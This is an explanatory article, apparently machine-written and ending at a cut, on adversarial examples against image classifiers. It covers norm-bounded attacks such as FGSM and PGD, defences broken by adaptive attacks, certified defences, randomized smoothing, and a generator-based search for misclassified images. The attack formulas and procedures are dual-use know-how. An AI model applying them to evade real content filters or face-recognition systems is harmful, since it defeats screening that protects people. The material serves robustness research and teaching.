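# Classifier defences once considered robust, and design responses to concept-based attacks

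## What are adversarial examples, and what does it mean to call a classifier robust?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda", "stop sign" or the digit 7. An adversarial example is an input that someone has made so that a classifier gets it wrong while people still label it correctly. Researchers have studied such inputs in deep neural networks since 2013. They matter in practice because classifiers screen for prohibited pictures, match faces and read road signs. They are also of scientific interest because a network can score very well on ordinary test images and still fail on a picture that people find easy to label.

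For years, most of this work concerned tiny changes to the pixels of an existing image, and a few defences against such changes gained a reputation for being robust. Generative models then let attackers create new images that people recognise at once but the classifier mislabels. *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) does this for one particular object or identity, for instance by generating the same corgi in new poses and places until the classifier errs. Whether such images count against a defence depends on what its designers claimed for it and how the terms of that claim are defined.

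### Classifiers and their gradients

A classifier, f, takes an image as a list of numbers, x, and returns one of k labels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, 150,528 in all, and researchers usually scale each value to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the classifier's many parameters, using labelled images, to lower the loss, a number that is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not.

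Training relies on the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. With the parameters held fixed, the same calculation can give the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value instead. Each slope shows whether brightening that pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss, so an attacker who has these slopes knows which way to change every pixel to make a mistake more likely.

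### The first examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, with all pixel values staying between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used a standard optimiser that balanced the size of r against the loss for the label l. This method worked on every image they tried, for every network they studied. They altered a set of quite different pictures so that AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

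The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a reason. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker moves each of n values by a small amount ε, always in the direction of the sign of its weight. If the weights have average magnitude m, the total moves by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.007 and 150,528 values, that is more than a thousand times the average weight, although no single pixel has changed visibly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that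 neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and proposed a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the parameters, y the correct label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this single step raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%. Repeating the step several times gives a stronger attack called projected gradient descent.

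*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements showing that an image and its adversarial counterpart usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network behaves less linearly along the adversarial direction than along a random one. These results contradict the premise of the linear explanation, but the attack can work even if that premise is false.

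### Norms, and why the limit is small

A norm measures the size of a change as a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest amount by which any one pixel value changes. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images if each pixel value is treated as a coordinate. If the L-infinity norm is limited to ε, an attacker can alter every pixel value, but none by more than ε. A limit on the L2 norm allows a few large alterations or many small ones. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change to an existing image that stays within such a limit.

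The usual setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, is an L-infinity limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), this is the most commonly reported setting on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by the full 8/255 produces a change with an L2 norm of about 1.74.

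The need for labels explains the small limit better than attackers' need for stealth does. Testing a classifier on an altered image requires knowing the right answer for that image, and asking people to label every altered image is slow and costly. If the change is small enough, the tester can copy the label from the original. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explicitly state the assumption that small changes under the chosen measure do not alter the true class. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this use of the norm "label propagation" and note that the rest of the space of possible images is hard to test automatically.

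Goodfellow and colleagues had a stricter argument for a small ε. Digital images often store 8 bits per value and discard any difference below 1/255, so a classifier should not react to a change that the file format would discard. This argument only supports limits below 1/255. A limit of 8/255 allows changes of eight storable steps, and Gilmer and colleagues observe that by 2018 the perturbations in use were mostly large enough to notice. The larger limit is instead based on the expectation that people would still give the same label, which is reasonable for most ordinary photographs.

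### Two sets of adversarial examples

The clearest statement of what the small limit leaves out comes from Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They introduce an oracle o, which stands for human judgement: for any image realistic enough for people to label, o(x) is the label people give. Let T be a set of test images. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

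Aₚ = { x : some x′ in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

In words, start from a test image that the classifier gets right and move no further than ε. The human label must stay the same and the classifier's label must change. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

Aᵤ = { x : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

where x ranges over all images that people can label. The starting image has gone, and so has ε. Every member of the first set belongs to the second, which is vastly larger.

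Aᵤ, the set of unrestricted adversarial examples, includes every ordinary mistake. If a classifier is right on 95% of its test images, one test image in twenty already belongs to Aᵤ before anyone attacks the classifier. An attacker can simply submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". Some defences make this attack easier by raising the ordinary error rate. No classifier with any test error is robust over the whole of Aᵤ, so finding a member of the set proves little. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, gives better criteria in the same paper: whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them, and whether different models share them.

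Definitions of adversarial examples still differ. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, describes them as modified samples that are similar to an original. Gilmer and colleagues count any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake as adversarial.

### Where the norm and the meaning part company

An image might consist of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternating black (0) and white (1). Shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere, so every pixel's value changes by 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. People still see the same stripes, but the two images are as far apart as an all-black image and an all-white one. This is the maximum distance possible between images of that size in both L-infinity and L2. A plain mid-grey image, which has no stripes, is only half as far from the original.

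Stripes are an extreme case, chosen for easy arithmetic, but photographs behave similarly. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a typical image by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is a large change in any norm of this family. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that slight rotations have the same effect. Conversely, deleting a few important edges can greatly change how an image looks even though the change is small in norm.

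Choosing a different norm does not help either. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes a behavioural study of small image changes in which no pixel norm, from the one that counts altered pixels up to L-infinity, fitted human perception. Three more complex measures also failed, including the distance between a deep network's internal representations. A limit on the norm therefore defines a region where it is mostly safe to copy the original image's label, but it does not identify exactly which images have the same meaning.

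### Robust against what?

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, the claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an unrestricted attacker could paint over the picture.

An attacker may want to cause any error or a specific one. An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the classifier returns anything other than "cat". A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns a wrong class the attacker chose, such as "dog". Targeted attacks are therefore harder, and their success rates are not comparable with those of untargeted attacks.

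A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, including its parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker may be able to do little more than submit images and read the classifier's answers. Real attackers are often limited to black-box access, but researchers prefer to test against white-box attacks. They do so because details of a classifier can leak, and because a classifier that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less, while the reverse does not hold.

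An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a classifier other than the one it was made for. Transfer lets a black-box attacker, who doesn't know the target's internals, build a substitute model, attack that, and send the resulting examples to the real target. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images. Examples made for the first caused only 5.9% error on the second. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

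For generated images, the most important part is what the attacker may change. Gilmer and colleagues sort the possibilities by what real attackers need. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally must keep it watchable but can crop it or add a border. A spammer can create an image from scratch, as long as it gets the advertisement across. Someone unlocking a stolen phone can hold up anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would have to make a change nobody could detect, and found no compelling case.

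A classifier is robust within a stated threat model if its answers stay correct under every change that threat model permits. For norm-bounded changes, researchers usually measure robustness as the share of test images on which this holds. Computing that share exactly is intractable in general, so they run the strongest attacks they can and report the remaining accuracy, which a better attack can later lower.

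A claim of robustness under one threat model does not carry over to another. Gilmer and colleagues took a defended MNIST classifier that, at the time, nobody had broken within its stated L-infinity limit of 0.3. When they altered only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing one straight line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the model. Under Carlini and colleagues' rule, neither result breaks the defence, because its designers never claimed it would resist such changes, but both results matter a good deal when judging its practical use.

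Carlini and colleagues think the small-change problem is worth solving because a classifier that fails under tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise treat resistance to norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient, and judge that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved. This argument supports using norm-bounded changes as a first test, but it gives no reason to expect that a classifier that passes will recognise a new picture of a familiar object.

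### Generative models and latent codes

An attacker who wants to search beyond images close to existing ones needs a source of new images that people will still label as intended. Generative models provide such images because they learn from a collection to produce others that could plausibly belong to that collection.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator scores as real. ("Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.) A conditional GAN also takes a label, so a user can request a 7 and get a new image of a 7 each time.

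Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. During training, a network learns to estimate the random noise that has been added to real images in varying amounts. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. A label or a written description can guide the process.

A GAN's generator starts from random numbers called the latent code, z. The code and the label y together determine the image, g(z, y). For a handwritten 7, the code determines the slant, the stroke thickness and whatever else the label leaves open. A small change to the code usually alters the image gradually, even when it changes many pixels by a large amount. An attacker with white-box access can follow the gradient of the classifier's loss back through the image to z, and so search over codes instead of pixels.

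Song and colleagues consider an ideal generator that could produce every realistic image and would always match the requested label. The unrestricted adversarial examples would then be exactly the images g(z, y) for which f(g(z, y)) ≠ y. The requested label y serves as the correct label, so no nearby photograph is needed. However, real generators sometimes draw a 7 that looks like a 1, and a search for misclassified images may well turn up these badly drawn ones. Song and colleagues therefore paid people to label the results.

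## Which defences were considered robust, and on what evidence?

In 2018, Song and colleagues used their generated images to attack adversarial training and certified defences, which they ranked as the strongest defences of the time. Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the prediction on a given input. Both gained this reputation by resisting norm-bounded perturbations when most other defences failed soon after publication.

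A claim that a defence is robust can rest on testing it with attacks or on a proof. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that attacks give only an upper bound on robustness, whereas a proof gives a lower bound but is much harder to obtain. If the attacks are weak, the upper bound may be far too high, as happened with defensive distillation.

### Defensive distillation

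The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network with its scores divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. They then trained a second network of the same design, also at temperature T, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels. They used the second network with T set back to 1 and expected it to respond more smoothly to changes in the pixels.

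Defensive distillation looked very effective in its first tests. It cut the success rate of an attack that alters a small number of pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on an MNIST network, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on a CIFAR-10 network. With the right settings, it shrank the gradients that attackers rely on by a factor of 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

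That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that the shrunken gradients were an artefact. A network whose scores are divided by 100 during training learns to make them about 100 times larger. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 5 points in an ordinary network. The slope of the probability with respect to that lead is then about e⁻⁵, or 0.007. After distillation at T = 100, the lead is about 500 points and the slope is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to store. The computed gradient is therefore zero, although the classification still depends on the same pixels.

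Carlini and Wagner fixed the old attack by dividing the scores by T again before computing the gradient. With this and two other small changes, the attack made the distilled network assign a chosen wrong class to 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 36.4 pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner concede that the comparison is not quite fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but the results show no sign that distillation added protection. Their longer paper introduced three stronger attacks, each using a different measure of the change to the image, and all three succeeded on 100% of images. It also showed that high-confidence adversarial examples made for an undefended network transfer to the distilled one, so an attacker does not need the distilled network's gradients.

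The original evaluation used an attack that nobody claimed was the best possible, so Carlini and Wagner asked designers to find out why an attack fails before treating the failure as evidence of robustness.

### Obfuscated gradients

Two years later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found the same fault in seven of the nine defences they examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None of the nine came with a proof of its claimed white-box robustness. The seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means that their design denied attackers a useful gradient but left the adversarial examples in place. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the seven completely and one partially, keeping to the threat model set out in each defence's original paper.

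They found three ways in which a defence can obscure the gradient, and built an attack technique for each.

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some step of the calculation has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros: with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in the pixel usually changes nothing in the row, so the slope is zero. The attacker runs the real encoding forwards but substitutes a smooth ramp when computing the gradient backwards.
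- **Stochastic gradients** come from random steps at test time. One defence resized and padded every image at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice was of little use for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many random choices.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly on its own output, which amounts to an extremely deep network. Purification defences, which pass the image through a generative model before classification, are the main example. The attacker approximates the repeated step, or searches over a different set of variables that avoids it.

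The designers of the random-resizing defence reported 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack. They had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but averaging over random choices reduced the accuracy to 0%. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was claimed to be 80% accurate on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone was more accurate under attack, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust.

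The published numbers for thermometer encoding already contained a clue. Adversarial examples transferred from another model cut its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. That is the wrong way round, because the attacker who knows more should never do worse. Athalye and colleagues list four more warning signs:

- one-step attacks beat many-step attacks;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
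- a larger limit does not raise the attacker's success;
- an attack with no limit at all fails to reach 100%.

They do not claim that the list catches every case.

After this study, researchers had good reason to discount any result that lacked an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. The claims of two of the nine defences held up. The adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A variant of adversarial training, which had claimed much less, kept 15% against attacks limited to changes half as large.

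### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss L small on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead ask for parameters that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

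E is the average over images x with labels y, and S is the set of permitted changes, here all δ whose L-infinity norm is at most ε. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. If the defender could bring this quantity close to zero, no permitted attack would work, whatever method the attacker used.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the solution. For each batch of training images, the procedure is as follows.

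1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting images, with their original labels.

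Steps 2 and 3 together are the update xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π returns each pixel to the permitted range. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 brightness levels each and limited the total change to each pixel to 8 levels. A pixel with an original value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack starts that pixel at 105 and the gradient is positive at each step, the value rises to 107, then to 109, which step 3 returns to 108.

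The robustness gained from adversarial training depends on the number of attack steps used in training and the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method at large perturbation limits, the network learned to handle the narrow set of examples that this method produces but had no resistance to the multi-step PGD attack. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

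The results with large networks were much better than any earlier results. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack, which used 100 steps and 20 random restarts. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The same CIFAR-10 architecture reaches 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered accuracy on them by about eight points.

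To test whether PGD is strong enough to stand in for every attacker, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based method would do much better. They also published their code and challenged others to break the models. Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 model and failed to push its accuracy below the level its designers had claimed. Together these results are good evidence of robustness but not proof, because the PGD runs could have missed a rare and much more damaging change. Athalye and colleagues also cite findings that training on L-infinity changes gives only limited robustness when the changes are measured differently.

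### Certified defences

Proving that a linear classifier is robust on a given image takes one line. With two classes, the classifier computes a score, the weighted sum of the pixel values, and picks the class by the score's sign. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the score can shift by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The fast gradient sign method produces this largest shift by moving every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With 1,000 weights of 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 10, so for ε = 8/255 the largest shift is about 0.314. An image with a score of 0.3 is not safe, but one with a score of 0.4 is safe from every attack within the limit, including attacks not yet invented.

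In a deep network the effective weights change as the pixels change, so the slope at the original image is not enough. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, instead use the largest total slope anywhere within the limit. Finding that maximum exactly is intractable, even for their networks with a single hidden layer, so they enlarge the set of possibilities to turn the problem into a semidefinite program, which standard methods can solve. Enlarging the set cannot lower the maximum, so the result is an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do. They also train the network to keep this bound small. Their MNIST network made 4.2% errors on unaltered images, with a proof that no attack changing each pixel value by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. Their later paper, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial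 examples* (2018), gives tighter bounds and covers networks of any depth built from ReLU units, the most common kind.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, had already extended provable defences to deeper networks by a different method. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is a bent line. The bend makes the set of reachable outputs hard to search. If a unit's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, for example, Wong and Kolter replace the bent line with the triangle whose corners are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). For an input of 0, the real unit outputs exactly 0, whereas the triangle permits anything from 0 to 0.5. The network relaxed in this way can therefore produce every output the real one can, along with others. If the relaxed network never gives a wrong class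 the highest score within the limit, neither does the real one.

This relaxation, which they call a convex outer bound, turns the search for the worst case into a linear program. Solving such a program for every image would still take too long, so Wong and Kolter compute a guaranteed bound on its answer with one backward pass through a slightly modified network. That is cheap enough to use during training. Their results on MNIST with ε = 0.1 put attacks and proofs side by side:

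| Training | Error, unaltered images | Error under PGD | Proven upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| With the convex bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

The bound is useless for the first network, but it places the second network's true worst-case error between 4.11% and 5.82%. In practice, the method can certify a network only if the network was trained to be certifiable, and on harder images this training increases errors. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, the certified network misclassified 21.73% of unaltered images, compared with 9.36% for the ordinary network.

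The method was also hard to scale to large datasets. Training the MNIST network took about five hours and between a hundred and a thousand times the computation of ordinary training. Wong and Kolter called the computation completely infeasible for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The certified limit of 0.1 was only a third of the 0.3 at which Mądry and colleagues had tested their MNIST network.

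### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained certificates for ImageNet using only the network's outputs. Earlier work had proposed the method with weaker guarantees. The method builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image x, it adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times. The output g(x) is the label that f gives most often.

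Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most common label on noisy copies of x, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same label for every image whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Since 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is (0.5/2) × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

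The proof considers the worst classifier f consistent with what we know. Suppose there are only two classes, and we know only that f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". When an attacker moves the image in some direction, that share falls fastest if f has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, at a distance of 1.28σ = 0.64 from x. If the attacker moves the image by 0.32, half of that distance, this worst f still labels about 74% of the noisy copies "cat". At 0.64 the share falls to exactly 50%, and beyond it g's prediction changes. Any other f that starts at 90% keeps at least as large a share. Since the worst f is a possible classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from the two class probabilities alone.

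The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so f can be as large as its designers like. Cohen and colleagues trained networks to classify noisy ImageNet photographs and chose the best noise level for each radius:

| L2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

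Random guessing would score 0.1%, so these are substantial results, and at the time no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet. But the radii are small. A change of L2 norm 1.0 can take one pixel value from black to white, or alter 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels each. A change of norm 0.64 spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 photograph moves each value by less than half a brightness level. The certificates also depend on sampling, because nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues instead estimate bounds on them from many noisy copies. The user can set the probability that the guarantee holds as close to 1 as desired, but a higher probability requires more samples.

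### What exactly a certificate guarantees

A certificate proves that one classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance ε of one input x, measured in one norm. It does not prove that the label is correct. If a tester knows the correct label of x and the classifier returns it, the certificate guarantees that the classifier also returns it for every image within ε. When the correct label is unknown, as it is in use, a classifier can have a valid certificate and still give the same wrong label to x and every image within ε.

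Wong and Kolter show that a certificate can rule out one kind of attack even without labels. Suppose an attacker takes a picture that the classifier gets right and changes its predicted label by moving it by at most ε. The altered picture then lies within ε of the original, which has a different predicted label, so it cannot receive a certificate. A system that flags every uncertified input will therefore catch all such attacks. It will also flag some harmless pictures, because an input can lack a certificate merely for lying near a boundary, or because the proof method is too loose.

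The percentages in certified results are shares of a particular set of test images. A new image has no guarantee until someone runs the calculation for it. The guarantee for an image x also doesn't cover images further than ε from x. Wong and Kolter mention small rotations, and specially made glasses that had fooled a face-recognition system, as attacks that their bound does not cover. Certificates for rotations and some other transformations need different methods. Song and colleagues say that their generated digits fooled both certified MNIST classifiers without breaking the certificates, which do not cover such images.

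### The "adversarially defended" ImageNet models

Papers that propose new attacks often test them on three ready-made ImageNet models under the heading "adversarially defended". None of the three is a PGD-trained classifier like those Mądry and colleagues made, and their designers had different aims.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained Inception V3 Adv on one-step adversarial examples in early work on adversarial training at the scale of ImageNet. Such training is weak evidence of robustness, because in Mądry and colleagues' experiments on smaller images, it gave no protection from multi-step attacks when the limit on perturbation size was large.

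Ensemble IncRes V2 was trained with ensemble adversarial training, a method by Tramèr and colleagues. The model is a single network, and "ensemble" refers to the other networks that supplied adversarial examples for its training. The method was meant to resist transferred attacks from an attacker who cannot see the model. Athalye and colleagues left this defence out of their study because Tramèr and colleagues claimed only black-box security for it. Mądry and colleagues observe that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks in the white-box setting.

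The training data for EfficientNet B7 Adv included adversarial examples because they improved the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

A white-box attack that defeats all three models therefore does not contradict any claim their designers made. A transferred attack on Ensemble IncRes V2 does test the model against the threat it was built for, provided that the changes to the input are of the small kind it was trained to resist. Success against any of the three is only weak evidence that an attack would defeat PGD-trained or certified classifiers, whose robustness is far better supported.

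### Norm-bounded robustness in 2026

Researchers now compare defences mainly on RobustBench, where the usual L-infinity limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Its main test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of different attacks that testers don't need to tune. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation loops at test time, because adaptive attacks have often broken them and a fixed test can overestimate their robustness. This rule excludes purification, and the competitive entries all use adversarial training.

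The largest recent improvement came from more training images. Diffusion models can produce millions of labelled pictures, and adversarial training uses them much as it uses real ones. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues added a second use for the same diffusion model. While it removes noise from a picture, its inner layers compute lists of numbers, called representations, that capture much of what the picture shows. During training, the classifier receives an adversarial version of an image, and the frozen diffusion model receives a slightly noisy version of the original. A small extra network translates the classifier's representation into the format of the diffusion model's. The training loss then has two parts:

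total loss = adversarial training loss + λ · (−similarity of the two representations)

with λ = 1.2. This rewards the classifier for describing an attacked image as the diffusion model describes the unattacked one. After training, the classifier runs alone, so the defence costs nothing extra in use.

In the table, the baseline is adversarial training with synthetic images, and accuracy under attack means accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual limit.

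| Data and network | Method | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | Baseline | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | With representations | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | Baseline | 74.40% | 54.34% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | With representations | 76.30% | 56.42% |

The CIFAR-10 networks trained on 50 million synthetic images and the ImageNet networks on 4 million. Their results are the best in Huang and colleagues' own comparison, but not the highest in the ranking. The comparison leaves out a 2024 scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, which had reached about 74% on CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet networks are medium-sized.

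The synthetic images account for most of the progress. Without them, a standard CIFAR-10 network reached 55.27% accuracy under attack, and the representations raised this to 57.71%. A similar network trained with 20 million synthetic images reached 67.31%, and the representations added only about half a point. The gain from the representations seems to depend on the diffusion model. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with a network of the same architecture trained to classify noisy images, accuracy under attack fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the baseline.

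The 72% is a large advance on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, and accuracy on unaltered images is also better. But for about 23% of CIFAR-10 images, the classifier is still right on the original and wrong after an attacker changes it by at most eight brightness levels. On ImageNet, with a limit of four levels, the figure is about 20%. Training for one norm also carries over only partly to another. The ImageNet network that keeps 56.42% accuracy under L-infinity attacks keeps 47.64% under attacks with an L2 norm of up to 2.

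## How did the first fully generated images fool defended classifiers?

Song and colleagues trained a generator on labelled images, used it to generate images of one class, and searched its output for images that a defended classifier put in another class. They did not start from any test image. They used three datasets of small images: MNIST, SVHN, which contains house numbers, and CelebA, whose celebrity portraits their classifier sorted into female and male. They chose these tasks because people find them easy, so paid workers could determine what each generated image showed.

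### The search for a misclassified image

The generator is part of an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), a conditional GAN with a third network, the auxiliary classifier, which learns to predict the class of both real and generated images. The generator is also trained to produce images that the auxiliary classifier assigns to the requested class.

Song and colleagues assumed that an attacker could get hold of many pictures. They trained the generator on every image in each collection, including the test images, but trained the classifiers only on the training images. The generator may therefore have picked up handwriting styles that the classifiers never saw.

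Suppose the attacker wants a picture of the source class s that the classifier f labels as the target class t. The attack looks for a latent code z that makes the following loss small:

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ = −log f(t | g(z, s))

L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

L₂ = −log c(s | g(z, s))

The term L₀ pushes the classifier towards the mistake. It falls as f(t | g(z, s)), the probability that the classifier gives to the target class, rises. L₀ is about 4.6 when this probability is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%.

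L₁ keeps the code close to z⁰, the random code where the search began. This keeps the pictures varied, because without it every search for a given class might end at the same one. Here ε applies to the code rather than the pixels, and each of the code's m entries can move by up to ε without adding to the sum. With ε = 0.1, an entry that moves by 0.05 adds nothing, while one that moves by 0.25 adds 0.15. The entries of z⁰ come from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, so a free movement of 0.1 is small.

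L₂ is meant to keep the picture in its source class, as judged by the auxiliary classifier c. It can help only if c and f tend to make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues hypothesise. They set its weight, λ₂, to zero in all their MNIST experiments, so in the tests on certified defences, nothing in the search checked whether a picture meant to show a 3 still looked like one. Keeping the digit recognisable depended on the generator and on staying near z⁰.

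The search runs as follows.

1. Draw a random code z⁰ and set z = z⁰.
2. Follow the gradient of L to adjust z, between 100 and 500 times depending on the experiment.
3. Give the resulting image to the classifier. Keep it if the classifier returns the target class. Otherwise discard it and start again from a new random code.

For an untargeted attack, L₀ changes so that it rewards whichever wrong class already has the highest probability.

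A second version of the attack also adds noise to the generated image, equal to ε_attack · tanh(τ), where τ has one adjustable value per pixel value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the noise changes no pixel value by more than ε_attack, which was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two collections. This version includes the older attacks as a special case. If a list of test images replaces the generator and the search must stay on one image, it can adjust only the noise, which makes it an ordinary norm-bounded attack.

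### Why such images should be common

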